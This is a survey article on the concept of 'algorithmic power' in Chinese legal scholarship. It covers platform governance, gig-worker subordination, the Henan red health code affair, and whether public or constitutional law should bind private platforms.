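# "Algorithmic power" (算法权力) in Chinese legal scholarship on AI governance

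## What the concept means and how Zhang Linghan set it out

In Chinese legal scholarship, algorithmic power (算法权力) means the capacity to use algorithms to direct people or decide for them. Legal scholars in China have written about it since about 2018, mostly with the country's large internet platforms in mind. They observe that a company whose software ranks, prices and expels people does something close to governing them. Many argue that such a company should face some of the restraints that constitutional and administrative law place on the state. Zhang Linghan's 2019 article is one of the best-known statements of the idea. Other scholars deny that an algorithm can be a power at all.

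An algorithm here is the series of steps by which a computer turns data into a result, such as which driver gets a fare, which product is listed first or whether an account stays open. A platform is a company that runs an online space where other people trade, publish or work, such as Taobao for shopping or Didi for taxi rides. Bao Yan, Ma Weibo and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the research for a management journal, define algorithmic power as control and influence over a person's conduct. They include watching how people work, setting standards for their behaviour and guiding what they think.

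### Power, right and the platform in between

The Chinese legal terms for power (权力) and right (权利) are both pronounced *quanli*. A power is authority over others, such as a tax office's authority to demand payment, while a right is an entitlement that a person can assert, such as the taxpayer's right to challenge the demand. Sun and Xiao (2024), in *How Digital Power Shapes the Rule of Law*, point out that "power" in legal writing has traditionally meant state or public power (公权力). In that usage, citizens and companies had private rights (私权利) in relation to the state.

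Public law's safeguards depend on that division. *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制* ("Risk scenarios of algorithmic administration and their legal regulation"; Hao Zhibin, 2023) recounts that China's Administrative Penalty Law requires the authorities to follow rules on notice, reasons, the person's reply and hearings. If Taobao closes a merchant's shop, the merchant may lose far more than a fine would have cost, but the statute does not bind Taobao because it is not an administrative organ. On the two-sided view, one private party has enforced a contract against another that agreed to the terms, and neither has exercised power in the legal sense, so the law that restrains power does not apply.

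In *智能互联网时代的法律变革* ("Legal change in the age of the intelligent internet"), Ma Changshan (2018), a law professor in Shanghai, describes how platforms write rules for their users, punish breaches and settle the resulting disputes. Ma calls these functions quasi-legislative, quasi-executive and quasi-judicial, and says that companies such as Taobao, JD.com and Tencent handle hundreds of thousands of disputes a year, but gives no source for the figure. Consent does little to limit these powers, because users mostly have to accept all of a platform's terms or not use it.

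Part of this authority comes from the business itself, because a marketplace with many sellers needs order and its operator is the one who can impose it. The state adds to this authority. Ma argues that officials have neither the time nor the technical means to police so many fast-changing transactions, so laws and regulations require operators to check real names, review content and assist enforcement. The Criminal Law also makes it an offence to refuse to carry out network-security duties. A platform that removes a post may therefore be acting for itself, for the state, or for both, and the user often cannot tell which.

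Zhou Hui, of the Institute of Law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *技术、平台与信息* ("Technology, platform and information") that power should not be treated as exclusive to public bodies, and that a company providing network services can hold it too. Some of that power comes from statutory authorisation and delegation by the state, but Zhou puts more weight on the advantages that certain private parties have over others in technology, information and control of the platform. The result is private power (私权力), which turns the old pairing of public power and private right into a relation among public power, private power and private right. The Chinese terms for private right (私权利) and private power (私权力) differ by one character and are pronounced the same.

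Under Zhou's scheme, a lawyer can describe Taobao as holding power and the merchant as holding a right against it, whereas the old pairing makes them equals, each with rights. The lawyer can then ask about abuse, limits and accountability. Zhou's examples of private power include published rules, such as Taobao's, direct interventions, and nudges, which steer choices without ordering anyone to do anything. A recommendation feed fits the description of a nudge well because it determines much of what its users see without forbidding anything.

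Zhou Hui (2024), in *双重秩序视角下的网络平台监管及其制度完善* ("Regulating online platforms from the perspective of a dual order"), describes a platform company as an ordinary market participant that also organises and governs the activity on its site. The law and the platform's own rules therefore create two orders that operate side by side. Zhou wants regulators to restrain both public and private power, but to adjust the platform's order cautiously.

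Ma uses the same three terms to map possible conflicts, but does not treat the alliances as fixed. Ma thinks the state often has reason to side with users against platforms, since both want to prevent monopoly and protect consumers. But the state and the platforms can also join forces, for the sake of growth or stability, to keep private rights in check, and platforms and users may combine against an overreaching state.

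Private power and algorithmic power overlap but are not the same. Private power is defined by who holds it, and algorithmic power by how it is exercised. A platform employee who reads a complaint and closes an account by hand uses private power without an algorithm, while a traffic authority that issues fines by automatic camera uses an algorithm to exercise public power. Much of the argument over Zhang's concept comes from confusing the two.

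### Where the idea came from

Chinese research on technology and power is older than the legal debate. Sun and Xiao trace it to studies of digital television in the late 1990s and find the phrase "digital power" in media studies by 2010. They say legal scholars turned their attention to algorithmic power in 2018, but the article they cite for that date is about transparency in the media, was published in the journal *China Publishing*, and is by a different Zhang, not Zhang Linghan. Two other articles from that year, Ma's and the legal scholar Zheng Ge's "The Law of Algorithms and the Algorithm of Law" (translated title), are better evidence that lawyers had taken up the theme.

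Sun and Xiao report that more than 50 articles on "algorithmic power" have since appeared in CNKI, the Chinese database of academic journals. The legal ones mostly deal with opaque algorithms, discrimination, privacy and fair procedure. Lv's bibliometric study covered 1,084 publications on algorithmic power, so it must have used much broader search criteria. Lv found that researchers cooperated only loosely and that no group of prolific authors had formed, which may help explain why the term has never had one agreed meaning.

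Many of the underlying ideas come from two American legal scholars. One of them, Lawrence Lessig, argued that "code is law", meaning that the design of software governs what people can do online, much as legal rules govern what they may do elsewhere. Ma infers that programmers increasingly act as legislators and bring their employers' preferences to the task. When a legislature passes a law, officials apply it and a court hears objections, so somebody can hesitate or disagree at each stage. A program, by contrast, applies the rules it contains automatically. Citing another Chinese scholar, Yu Shengfeng, Ma adds that making a rule, enforcing it and judging under it become a single operation in code.

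Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* examines the secrecy with which firms sort and score people, using methods that those people cannot inspect. Ma takes from the book the demand that anyone who doubts a result should be able to examine how it was produced, and combines this with a call for audits of algorithms. Lessig's thesis helps to explain why software can rule people, and Pasquale's helps to explain why they find it so hard to object. Neither was writing about a legal order that reserved the word "power" for the state, so Chinese scholars had to work out for themselves where algorithmic power belongs in public law.

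### Zhang's article of 2019

Zhang Linghan is a professor at the Institute of Data Law of the China University of Political Science and Law. According to *Zhang Linghan*, a profile by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, she is a member of the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI and has advised on Chinese legislation for years. Her article 算法权力的兴起、异化及法律规制 ("The rise, alienation and legal regulation of algorithmic power") appeared in the law journal 法商研究 in 2019. As its title indicates, it argues first that algorithmic power has arisen, then that it has gone wrong, and finally that the law should respond. Later scholars attribute only a few specific points to her, and much of the detail below comes from them.

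Bao and colleagues cite a later work by Zhang, from 2022, alongside Zhou Hui and Pasquale, for the claim that a new form of power has quietly begun to control people who work for platforms. Chen Canqi (2023), in *平台滥用算法权力的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of platforms' abuse of algorithmic power"), explains how platforms acquire this power. A platform collects data on what people do, uses it to predict how well they will work, what they want or whether they will repay a loan, and then makes decisions about them based on the resulting profile. Chen attributes the platform's control to its technical lead, its data and constant contact with users, and its capital. This power is de facto, since no statute confers it, and the people subject to it may not know that the platform has made any decision about them.

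Hao quotes only one phrase of Zhang's, and it concerns who uses the power: 公私部门的算法权力交织, the interweaving of algorithmic power in the public and private sectors. The phrase takes the concept beyond a complaint about big companies. Hao, who writes about government by algorithm, treats this interweaving as the central problem for regulation, because a platform now often stands between an authority and a citizen who once dealt with each other directly.

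Cases collected by other scholars show how this can happen. Ma recounts one from Colorado, where programmers from private companies wrote more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's public benefits system between September 2004 and April 2007. Thousands of people were treated unjustly as a result. The state had authority over benefits, but contractors who lacked the relevant background wrote the rules that in practice decided each claim. Hao describes a Chinese case from the Covid-19 pandemic, in which faulty location data turned a person's health code red. The code stayed red even after the location was corrected, and the person went into quarantine. In both cases a public body acted on the output of a system it did not fully control, so a lawyer who examined only the official decision, or only the software, would miss part of what went wrong.

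Alienation (异化) is the middle term of Zhang's title. The Chinese word is also the usual translation of Marx's "alienation", but in this literature it means more plainly that a power turns away from its proper purpose and against the people it affects. The standard example is 大数据杀熟, literally "using big data to slaughter regulars", the practice of charging loyal customers more because their data suggest that they will pay. *大数据杀熟定价算法的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of pricing algorithms that exploit regular customers") attributes this practice to the alienation of algorithmic power, together with opaque algorithms and the digital divide. Ma gives a ride-hailing example, in which an app uses data on its users' habits to quote big spenders a higher fare and give small spenders a poorer chance of getting a car. Chen also lists malicious bans, misuse of data and encroachment on public authority as abuses.

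To claim that a power has become alienated, or strayed from its purpose, one has to know what that purpose was. A state organ's purpose is usually set out in a statute. A company's pricing software exists to make money, and if it charges regular customers more, it is arguably doing its job. The claim of alienation therefore assumes that a platform owes something to its users, or to the public, beyond its contractual promises.

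Sun and Xiao compare what drives companies and governments in their work on "digital power", a broader concept that also covers control through data and other digital technology. They argue that companies pursue profit and restrain themselves poorly, but the law can restrain them from outside. Governments have decision-making procedures that should limit them, but they prize speed, can justify almost any expansion by appealing to safety, and act through officials with their own interests. If that is right, public algorithmic power can go wrong as readily as private power, and a theory that addresses only platforms would be incomplete.

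The secondary sources cover Zhang's recommendations less fully than her description of algorithmic power. Sun and Xiao say only that she and Zheng Ge stressed the need for new protections of rights in the face of intelligent algorithms. In the three-sided scheme, that remedy strengthens private right but leaves the platform's power in place. Hao discusses two such rights, a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision and a right not to be subject to decisions made by automated means alone, but does not credit either to Zhang's 2019 article. These rights rely on their holders to invoke them, and someone who does not know that an algorithm has made a decision is unlikely to demand reasons for it. In a survey of 6,941 people cited by Hao, about 56 per cent had little or no clear idea of how companies use algorithms.

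Zhang's later work moves towards placing duties on decision-makers. A 2020 article dealt with the conflict between automated decisions and due process in administration, and her 2021 book, 权力之治 (roughly, "The governance of power"), kept the word "power" in its title. By 2024 the emphasis had changed. In *算法技术的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of algorithmic technology"), a joint project with the Hangzhou Internet Court, Chen Zengbao and Zhang Linghan (2024) call algorithms a basic technology of cyberspace. They want rules that make algorithms fairer, more transparent and easier to explain, and want lawmakers to weigh users' digital rights against the development of the industry.

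Hao accepts Zhang's account of the interweaving of state and platform power but argues that "algorithmic power" is the wrong concept for regulating it. Hao writes that scholars disagree about what the term covers, and that those who use it tend to study state power or platform power in isolation and neglect the rights of the individual who faces both.

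## Whether an algorithm is a power, and who holds it

Four of the articles Hao cites show the disagreement he complains of. Tan Jiusheng and Fan Xiaoyun (2021) hold that algorithms are a power. Yu Miao (2022) equates algorithmic power with platform power, and Zhao Yiding and Chen Liang (2021) see capital as the operator behind it. Dou Xiaodong and Ouyang Enqian (2022) deny that algorithms are a power at all. The choice among these views affects whom the law holds responsible when an algorithm harms someone.

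### What the rival answers turn on

Hao reports that Tan and Fan treat domination (支配力) as enough for power. On this view, a delivery app that assigns a rider's orders and sets the delivery times has power, because the rider's conduct follows the software. Dou and Ouyang answer that people do the coercing. Somebody at the company decided to penalise late riders, and the program carries out that decision.

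Whether an algorithm is a power depends largely on how power is defined. Wang Xixin (2025), in *数字行政与行政职权配置的变革逻辑* ("Digital administration and the changing allocation of administrative powers"), cites the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship can carry out their will despite resistance. This definition requires an actor with a will, so a program can only be a means of exercising power. Tan and Fan require only an effect on conduct. The two camps could therefore disagree about whether the delivery app's algorithm is a power even if they agreed on all the facts about the app.

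"Domination" may also be too strong a word. In *法社会学视角下的算法规避及其规制* ("Evasion of algorithms and its regulation from the perspective of legal sociology"), Qiu Yaokun (2023) describes how people evade algorithms by staying out of a system's reach, adjusting their behaviour to satisfy it, or feeding it confusing signals. This is possible because borderline cases require weighing interests in ways that programmers cannot fully turn into rules. Qiu still considers algorithmic power effective overall, since most people do not evade it, and thinks a little evasion usefully limits it.

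Yu's answer gives an injured person a company to sue. But it leaves out public bodies, such as a traffic authority that uses cameras to issue fines. Zhao and Chen's answer helps explain why companies design their software as they do, but a court cannot give orders to "capital", only to a particular company or investor.

Hu Ling's 2024 book on digital architecture and law develops the argument about capital. In a review of the book, *Digital Architecture and Law*, Sharma writes that Hu treats accounts, data pools, algorithms and scoring systems as a single mechanism of production, in which steering users is the main way to make a profit. If so, a law that dealt only with algorithms would cover one of the mechanism's four parts. Hu wants the state to provide a unified digital identity that would open up closed platforms. Sharma doubts that the state can be trusted with this, because it has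 its own interests and has itself begun to turn data into an economic asset.

Zhang Aijun and Sun Yuxun (2021), in *算法权力及其国家能力形塑的主体透视* ("Algorithmic power and the shaping of state capacity"), attribute algorithmic power to both the state and capital. In their account, the state uses it to govern and tends to extend it, capital uses it for profit and political influence, and the public is subject to both.

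### Hao's alternative

If an algorithm is a power, Hao asks, should the law regulate the algorithm or the power? Rules for algorithms cover matters such as accuracy and testing, while rules for power cover who may decide, on what authority and subject to what appeal. Hao mentions a place that withdrew more than 1,000 traffic violations because of a fault in its camera system. Better testing might have prevented those errors, but it would not have settled whether a machine should issue penalties at all.

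Hao proposes to regulate 算法法权 (*suanfa faquan*) instead. The term 法权 covers both power and right, two words that share the character 权. The English abstract of Hao's article translates the phrase as "algorithmic legal rights", which leaves out power. Hao takes 法权 from the legal scholar Tong Zhiwei, who uses it for all the social interests that the law recognises and protects, whether as rights or as powers. These interests form a whole, so one part cannot grow or shrink without affecting the others. In government by algorithm, the law would have to balance public power, private power and private rights against one another, including in the relation between platforms and individuals.

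Hao holds that the government remains the only administrative subject, meaning the body that answers under administrative law, however much of the work a platform does. An authority therefore cannot shift the blame to its supplier. In Hao's account, the platform answers to the government under their agreement and owes individuals duties such as notice and data security.

Hao also hopes that platforms will use their data to keep a check on the government. As the legal basis, he cites one provision that requires data brokers to verify the parties to a transaction, and another that requires those who process personal information to assess the impact of automated decisions beforehand. Neither obviously authorises a platform to supervise a public authority, and a company that depends on government contracts has little reason to try.

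Hao's new concept makes it harder to study the state or the platform in isolation, but it does not settle whether an algorithm can be a power. A reader who doubts that it can will also doubt two of his three components, "algorithmic public power" and "algorithmic private power".

### A worker managed by an app

Labour law protects workers because they are subordinate to an employer. Scholars usually distinguish personal subordination, where the employer decides when, where and how people work, from economic dependence and from membership of the firm's organisation. People who work through an app can often choose their own hours, so they look independent on these tests. Tian Silu (2022), in *技术从属性下雇主的算法权力与法律规制* ("Employers' algorithmic power under technological subordination and its legal regulation"), argues that they are subordinate in another way, through the technology they work with.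 The app tracks them, gives them instructions, rates them and assigns jobs based on those ratings.

Tian considers the algorithm itself neutral and not a power. It becomes part of a power when an employer uses it to run a business and control its workers. Employers already have authority to manage labour (劳动管理权), which legal theorists derive from the need for order in an enterprise, from ownership of the means of production or from the labour contract. Tian treats the employer's algorithmic power as a technical extension of that authority. He accepts that all three theories help explain it, but stresses the contract, because a power that depends on the worker's agreement is easier to limit.

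This account agrees with Dou and Ouyang that people are responsible for the coercion, and with Zhao and Chen that capital lies behind it. It adds that the software makes the employer harder to see. Tian quotes the American economist Richard Edwards's observation that factory workers came to object to the speed of the production line rather than the tyranny of the boss. An app hides the employer even better than a production line does, because the worker deals with a program and the company can deny that it employs anyone.

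Tian's main test is whether technical control has gone so far that workers have lost their autonomy. A court would ask, for example, whether they can refuse the program's instructions, whether the system alone sets their conditions, and whether they must accept its monitoring and assessment. He does not want courts to apply the test mechanically or on its own.

Courts and officials have disagreed about similar facts. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court gave Uber drivers some labour-law rights without classing them as employees. It reasoned that once drivers logged on, the company restricted their freedom to turn down trips and monitored them through acceptance rates and passengers' ratings. Officials at the US National Labor Relations Board had concluded in a 2019 memorandum that Uber did not control its drivers and merely connected them with customers. Tian also compares two Beijing cases against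 the same technology company on nearly identical facts. The court found an employment relationship where the worker had died, but not where the worker had suffered an ordinary injury. Tian rightly rejects this approach, since the severity of an accident does not show who controlled the work beforehand.

For the worker, most of the rival answers will often point to the same company. Yu would hold the platform responsible, Dou and Ouyang would look for the people who set its rules, and Tian would look for the employer. Tan and Fan's answer captures what it is like to take orders from a program, but it needs a further step to identify a defendant. The difficult cases arise when one firm hires the worker and another writes the software. Tian's emphasis on control is more useful in those cases than a label such as "platform power", because a court can ask what each firm decided.

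### The red health codes in Henan

During the Covid-19 pandemic, China's health codes showed a person's supposed risk of infection as green, yellow or red on a phone. In June 2022, customers of several village banks in Henan province could not withdraw their savings. They went to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to pursue the matter, and their codes turned red. The city's inquiry found 1,317 affected depositors. 446 had scanned a venue code on entering Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were not in the city but had scanned a Zhengzhou code that someone sent them.

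Liang Xin and Liu Tianying (2024), in *自动化行政裁量中算法风险感知的特征与演化研究* ("Perceptions of algorithmic risk in automated administrative discretion"), studied how people reacted to this affair on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform. They collected 33,890 posts from 2021 and 2022 that mentioned health codes, kept the 6,108 about the affair and added 3,220 comments, for a total of 9,328 texts. They scored the texts for sentiment, sorted them by topic and compared five kinds of account: ordinary users, opinion leaders with more than 10,000 followers, professional experts, news media and government bodies.

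Discussion spread within a day and peaked at about 900 posts a day. Sentiment fell sharply in June. On 8 July depositors reported a second round of red codes, which the city's big data bureau blamed on a system upgrade. The number of posts rose almost as high as before, but sentiment did not collapse again. Liang and Liu credit the government's faster response. That is plausible, but on 11 July the province also announced that it would start advancing depositors their money, which could have calmed people by itself.

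Opinion leaders were by far the most negative group, while experts and the media were positive. These comparisons need some caution because the scores give more weight to posts with many likes and reposts and add up the sentiment of the comments, so a popular account can score far more negative than an obscure one that posts the same words. The expert group also contributed only 49 posts. Liang and Liu report strong geographical clustering too, but they measured it with Moran's index and got 0.031, where 0 means no pattern and 1 means the strongest clustering.

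The study shows that people were angry, but not whether they blamed the algorithm or the officials. Abuse of power was the theme of about 12 per cent of posts from government accounts and 5 per cent of those from opinion leaders, but was not among the main themes of ordinary users' posts. Liang and Liu acknowledge that their method describes perceptions and cannot explain how algorithmic risk arises.

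Liang and Liu therefore base their explanation of the affair more on theory than on the Weibo data. They trace algorithmic power to two sources, the authority that government gives to an algorithm and the rights, such as privacy, that citizens give up to it. A health score bound people only because local governments made the code a condition of travelling and returning to work. Liang and Liu then treat the government as a principal and the officials and programmers who run the system as its agents. They conclude that in Henan a few agents in local government abused a tool meant for disease control.

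That conclusion fits Dou and Ouyang's view better than it fits the rival views. The depositors' codes did restrict their conduct, as Tan and Fan would expect, but only after officials misused the system. Yu's answer doesn't help much here, because no platform company was using the codes for its own ends and there is no sign that capital was directing them. Under Hao's approach, the government would be answerable no matter who had built or run the software. Still, the algorithm mattered because it disguised what the officials were doing. Many depositors at first assumed they had been near an infected person, which they could hardly have assumed if the police had ordered them to stay at home.

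The principal-agent account also assumes that the government did not want what its agents did. Miao is less trusting of the state. In *Rule by Algorithm*, a summary of her 2025 article on health codes and social credit, she argues that the Chinese state uses algorithmic systems to supplement law in routine matters and to bypass it in politically sensitive ones. A health code's colour can take away a person's freedom of movement without a decision by an officer or a court that the person could challenge, and it appears more scientific and less political than a travel ban. She calls this "algorithmic authoritarianism". The Henan affair partly supports both accounts. People's Daily Online, a state outlet, condemned the red codes, and Zhengzhou opened an inquiry within four days of the first reports, which suggests that the officials had gone further than the state would defend. But the city's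 own disciplinary body ran the inquiry, and the system had let officials confine people without first having to justify it to anyone.

Responsibility is harder to trace when nobody has deliberately abused the system, as with the incorrect benefit rules in Colorado. Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制* ("Legal control of algorithms in automated administration"), sees a general risk that private designers will rewrite the law as they translate it into code. Wang Xixin finds similar shifts of power between public bodies. A provincial data centre may have no authority to decide anything, yet it can influence other agencies by delaying their access to data or changing the required format. If a decision goes wrong, the data supplier, the software contractor and the agency that signed it can each blame the others.

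Wang Xixin calls this a "data control effect" (数据控制效应) and not a power, because no law has conferred it. He proposes finding out where control has gathered in practice, then either giving it a proper legal basis or removing it. He also describes a test from Danish administrative law, under which an authority may treat outsourced software as mere technical help if the programmers cannot decide any legal questions while doing their work. If the authority cannot understand and control how the system reaches decisions, it has handed over public power and needs a statute allowing this. The test is useful because it depends on who actually controls a decision, whatever scholars call that control.

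### Digital power and the "third domain"

Sun and Xiao agree that an algorithm is not a power until somebody applies it to relations between people. They find the term "algorithmic power" too narrow and want to replace it with "digital power". Engineers can make a surveillance system accurate and transparent, but they cannot decide which street corners it should watch. A company that controls the flow of data between other firms may also hold power that an inspection of its algorithms would miss. Sun and Xiao add that legal scholars who treat algorithmic power purely as a matter of due process can overlook whether the rules built into a system are legitimate.

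Their other argument concerns large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce text. Sun and Xiao write that ChatGPT can synthesise content, improves through human feedback and adapts to many situations, so it does not rely on algorithms alone. This is doubtful as a technical claim, because a language model is itself an algorithm in the broad sense of the word. The argument is stronger if "algorithm" means only a set of rules written out by a programmer. A language model's behaviour depends heavily on its training data and on the people who judged its answers, and a regulator who examined only the code would learn little about either.

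"Digital power" therefore covers more of what companies and governments do, but it is less precise. Sun and Xiao discuss price discrimination, cyberattacks, smart cars and private digital money under this heading, and it is hard to think of one legal duty that would suit them all. They define digital power as "a unidirectional coercive power", which seems to exclude a recommendation feed that steers people without forcing them. They also say it turns the digital ecosystem into "a rule of law order", so a platform that governed its users arbitrarily might not count as having digital power.

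Zhou Shangjun and Huang Dejun (2026), in *数字权力的"第三领域"属性* ("The 'third domain' attribute of digital power"), keep the term but object to dividing digital power into public and private forms, as Sun and Xiao do, because they think this reduces digital power to old kinds of power with new tools. They borrow "third domain" from the historian Philip Huang, who used it for the space where people settled civil disputes under the Qing dynasty, between the informal community and the formal court. In their digital version, public and private life merge, technical settings and protocols contain the rules, and constant feedback keeps order. Zhou and Huang call the power in this domain an "intermediate power" (中间权力) and want to balance it with "intermediate rights" and duties.

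The idea suits privately owned platforms that provide services on which the public and the state depend. It is much less helpful for identifying who holds power, because Zhou and Huang say that digital technology is itself a subject of power. They give the example of a housing estate where a facial recognition gate shuts out owners who have not paid their management fees. In their view, the technical system itself exercises this power, not the government or the management company. Yet somebody must have connected the gate to the payment records and decided to keep debtors out. Zhou and Huang also rely on Weber to show that power does not need a state, but his definition is about one person imposing their will on another, which a gate cannot do because it has no will.

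They describe "intermediate power" as a means of classification that does not yet directly affect legal rights, duties or institutions, and warn against applying it to every kind of digital control. They also expect public and private to remain the basic categories for the foreseeable future. A judge hearing a complaint about the gate would still have to decide whether the management company was responsible. Zhengzhou's investigators could not have held anyone to account if they had concluded that the health code system acted by itself.

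## Whether public law should bind private platforms

Even when a company is clearly responsible for its software, the rules it must follow remain unsettled. Suppose a hotel orders two hundred kettles in one week from a merchant on a large shopping platform. An automated rule classifies the orders as fake sales and moves the shop from the first page of search results to the twentieth. The merchant loses most of its customers despite having done nothing wrong. China's Administrative Penalty Law does not bind the platform, but many Chinese legal scholars want platforms to meet similar standards of notice, reasons and a hearing.

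### The case for public-law limits

Some Chinese legal scholars argue that principles of public law should apply to platforms, at least in part. They reason that platforms control users who cannot easily leave, that this control works like public authority, and that contract and competition law do not restrain it enough.

In *网络平台的公共性及其实现* ("The public nature of online platforms and its realisation"), which deals mainly with e-commerce, Liu Quan (2020) of the Central University of Finance and Economics argues that merchants stay on a platform because they cannot take their reputation with them and because a few large sites attract most of the buyers. China's market regulator took a similar view in 2021, when it fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for forcing merchants to choose between Alibaba and its rivals. In *互联网平台处罚权的法律规制* ("Legal regulation of internet platforms' power to punish"), Liu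 Quan (2025) recounts the regulator's finding that merchants had built up regular customers, sales records and reviews on Alibaba's platform and would find it costly to move. The premise that merchants cannot easily leave is weaker for small platforms, and for merchants who already sell on several.

Platforms resemble public authorities in what they do to their users. Taobao's rules provide for more than ten kinds of measure, from warnings and lower search rankings to closing a shop. Merchants seldom sue, partly because they fear retaliation, so the platform's decision is usually final. Liu Quan nevertheless calls this private power, because users' agreement with a platform is commercial, not political. The 2025 article also rejects the idea that the state has authorised platforms to punish people. If it had, users could sue platforms under administrative law, which they cannot do. Liu Quan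 traces the power instead to rights that users give up when they join and to duties that the state imposes on platforms.

Platforms' legal duties to police content strengthen the argument for binding them by public law. In *网络平台信息内容规制结构的公法反思* ("Public-law reflections on how platforms regulate content"), Kong Xiangwen observes that the law is vague about what content is illegal and what platforms must do to police it. Platforms may then remove too much, without being bound by the rules that would apply to an official. This argument is harder to make about purely commercial decisions, such as which product to show first.

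On contract law, Liu Quan describes two cases against Shanghai Xunmeng, which runs the shopping platform Pinduoduo. Merchants objected to a rule that made sellers of fake goods pay ten times the value of their sales. The court said this was not ordinary compensation for breach of contract, since the money went to consumers and the rule covered a vast number of users. It left businesses to judge whether the amount was reasonable. In another case, a court described an online game company as the "manager" of its game and upheld its power to ban a player, but excused it for giving no warning because the contract did not require one. Liu Quan rightly sees a contradiction in treating the company as an authority when it punished the player but as an ordinary contracting party when the player asked for a fair procedure.

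Courts can use the law on standard terms to strike out an unfair clause, but that law is little help when a platform misapplies a fair one, which may be what happened to the kettle merchant. Competition law is mainly concerned with harm to competition and usually requires proof that the platform dominates a market. Ding Guofeng (2024), in *双重身份属性下双边平台"二选一"行为的反垄断规制* ("Antitrust regulation of forced exclusivity on two-sided platforms"), says that competition law has worked poorly even against forced exclusivity. The Alibaba fine shows that it can work, and the regulator condemned Alibaba's use of search demotion as a punishment. But the kettle merchant is complaining about a factual mistake, which competition law was not designed to correct.

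### What Liu Quan would require

Liu Quan proposes both procedural and substantive standards. Before deciding against a user, a platform should notify them, give reasons where necessary and listen to their defence. It should also let users take part in making its rules.

The substantive standards come from administrative law. Proportionality requires a platform to choose the mildest measure that will work, and to avoid harm out of proportion to the benefit. Equality rules out unjustified differences in treatment, such as charging regular customers more. Under the protection of legitimate expectations, a platform should not change its rules arbitrarily, and when it has good reason to change them, it should compensate users who reasonably relied on the old ones.

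The 2025 article applies these ideas to the penalties platforms impose, including search demotion. It argues that a platform should have a person investigate when a user disputes an automated finding. In court, the platform should also have to prove the facts behind the penalty. A Shanghai court took this approach in a case about "likes", where the platform claimed that a user had disrupted its order but could not show that the likes had done serious damage.

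The kettle merchant could therefore ask for notice of the demotion, the reason for it and a human check of the hotel's orders. If the orders still looked suspicious, the merchant could argue that the platform should have started with a warning. *平台规则效力判定标准的重构* ("Reconstructing the standard for the validity of platform rules") would let the merchant challenge the rule itself. It places platform rules between contract and law, and would void a rule if the platform exceeded its authority, skipped the proper procedure or breached proportionality or non-discrimination.

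These standards would achieve little if courts refused to apply them. Liu Quan cites a dispute over the criteria that Tmall, Alibaba's site for established brands, used in 2018 to decide which merchants could stay. The court held that the criteria were for Tmall to decide and that judges should not assess whether they were reasonable. In a case against Taobao, another court left that question to Taobao's users. Liu Quan wants judges to respect a platform's autonomy but still examine whether its rules and penalties are fair. The later article adds that legislation is needed too, because Chinese judgments bind only in the individual case and many users will not pay to litigate.

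In the 2020 article, Liu Quan warns that treating platforms exactly like the state could raise costs and hold back new business models, and recommends weighing costs against benefits case by case. That leaves much undecided, especially for search results. Under the 2025 article's test, a measure is a penalty only if it is punitive, which excludes measures that merely stop a violation or limit the damage. But rankings change constantly for commercial reasons, and no platform could hold a hearing about each change. A platform could describe the kettle shop's demotion as an adjustment for relevance, and the merchant would have to show that it was a punishment before any safeguards applied.

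### Constitutional rights between private parties

Another way to bind platforms is through the Constitution. A fundamental right is normally a claim against the state, but many constitutional lawyers think that such rights also affect relations between private parties. Liu Airu (2024) distinguishes three versions of this doctrine in *网络平台行为规制中的基本权利私人间效力论之否定* ("Against the effect of fundamental rights between private parties in platform regulation"):

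- Under direct effect, a court can apply a constitutional right to a private dispute as it would apply a statute.
- Under indirect effect, the court applies ordinary private law but interprets it in the light of the right.
- Under the state's duty to protect, the state must use its laws and courts to protect people's rights against others, including private companies.

Under direct effect, the kettle merchant could invoke property rights against the platform. Under indirect effect, the merchant would ask the court to interpret a private-law principle such as good faith with those rights in mind. Under the duty to protect, the merchant could bring a complaint against the state for giving merchants too little protection. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can hear such complaints, but China has no equivalent court.

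Zhang Zhanjiang (2025) shows how the duty to protect could work through an ordinary statute. *基本权利功能视野下平台经济不正当竞争认定范式重塑* ("Recasting the test for unfair competition in the platform economy") bases the test on which fundamental right protects the conduct and whether one party has infringed another's rights. If there is an infringement, the law must first ensure that the victim has enough protection. Otherwise, it need only avoid restricting competition too much.

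Yang Qingwang and Wang Haiying (2025) accept that fundamental rights should have a limited effect on platforms. In *数字平台权力法律规制的法理基础与制度建构* ("The legal regulation of the power of digital platforms"), they argue that platforms have upset a legal system designed to use rights to check power. They would rank fundamental rights by value, vary a platform's duties according to that ranking, and add procedural and substantive duties from public law. This avoids treating every deleted comment as a major constitutional dispute, but it makes the result depend on the ranking. If a merchant's business interests rank below personal dignity, for example, the owner of the kettle shop may get less protection than a user whom the platform has publicly shamed.

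Liu Airu argues that the Chinese Constitution does not bind platforms and should not. It has no provision from which a court could easily derive such an effect, and China's data protection law does not expressly impose fundamental rights duties on platforms. A state needs a constitution because people deliberately gave it the power to coerce them, whereas a platform has only market power. Liu Airu adds that if platforms had such duties, their own fundamental rights would have to give way whenever a user's rights were at stake.

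The last point is not convincing. The EU's Digital Services Act, which Liu Airu discusses, requires platforms to consider users' fundamental rights when restricting content, but also protects the platforms' own rights. The contrast with the state is also overstated, since the law requires some of the policing that platforms do.

Liu Airu's stronger evidence is a pair of cases from 2011 and 2012, in which a Belgian copyright society wanted an internet provider and a social network to filter what their users shared. The EU's Court of Justice found that ordinary EU law already forbade such general monitoring. It then weighed the fundamental rights of everyone involved and reached the same answer, so the constitutional analysis added nothing.

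In other cases, weighing rights changed the outcome, and Liu Airu thinks it made the law less predictable. Estonia's courts held the news site Delfi liable for its readers' defamatory comments, although Estonian and EU rules appeared to exempt it from monitoring them. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in 2015, and Delfi came to check up to 10,000 comments a day. In two decisions on the same day in 2019, Germany's Constitutional Court sided with a man who objected to online reports of a murder about thirty years earlier, but not with a company manager who objected to a seven-year-old programme about the treatment of staff. Liu Airu finds it hard to see why the manager had the weaker case.

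Liu Airu also criticises a 2019 order that made Facebook restore a small German party's account before the European elections, arguing that the party could have campaigned by email or on other networks. This order is weaker evidence because it was temporary. The court weighed the harm of delay and did not finally decide whose rights should prevail.

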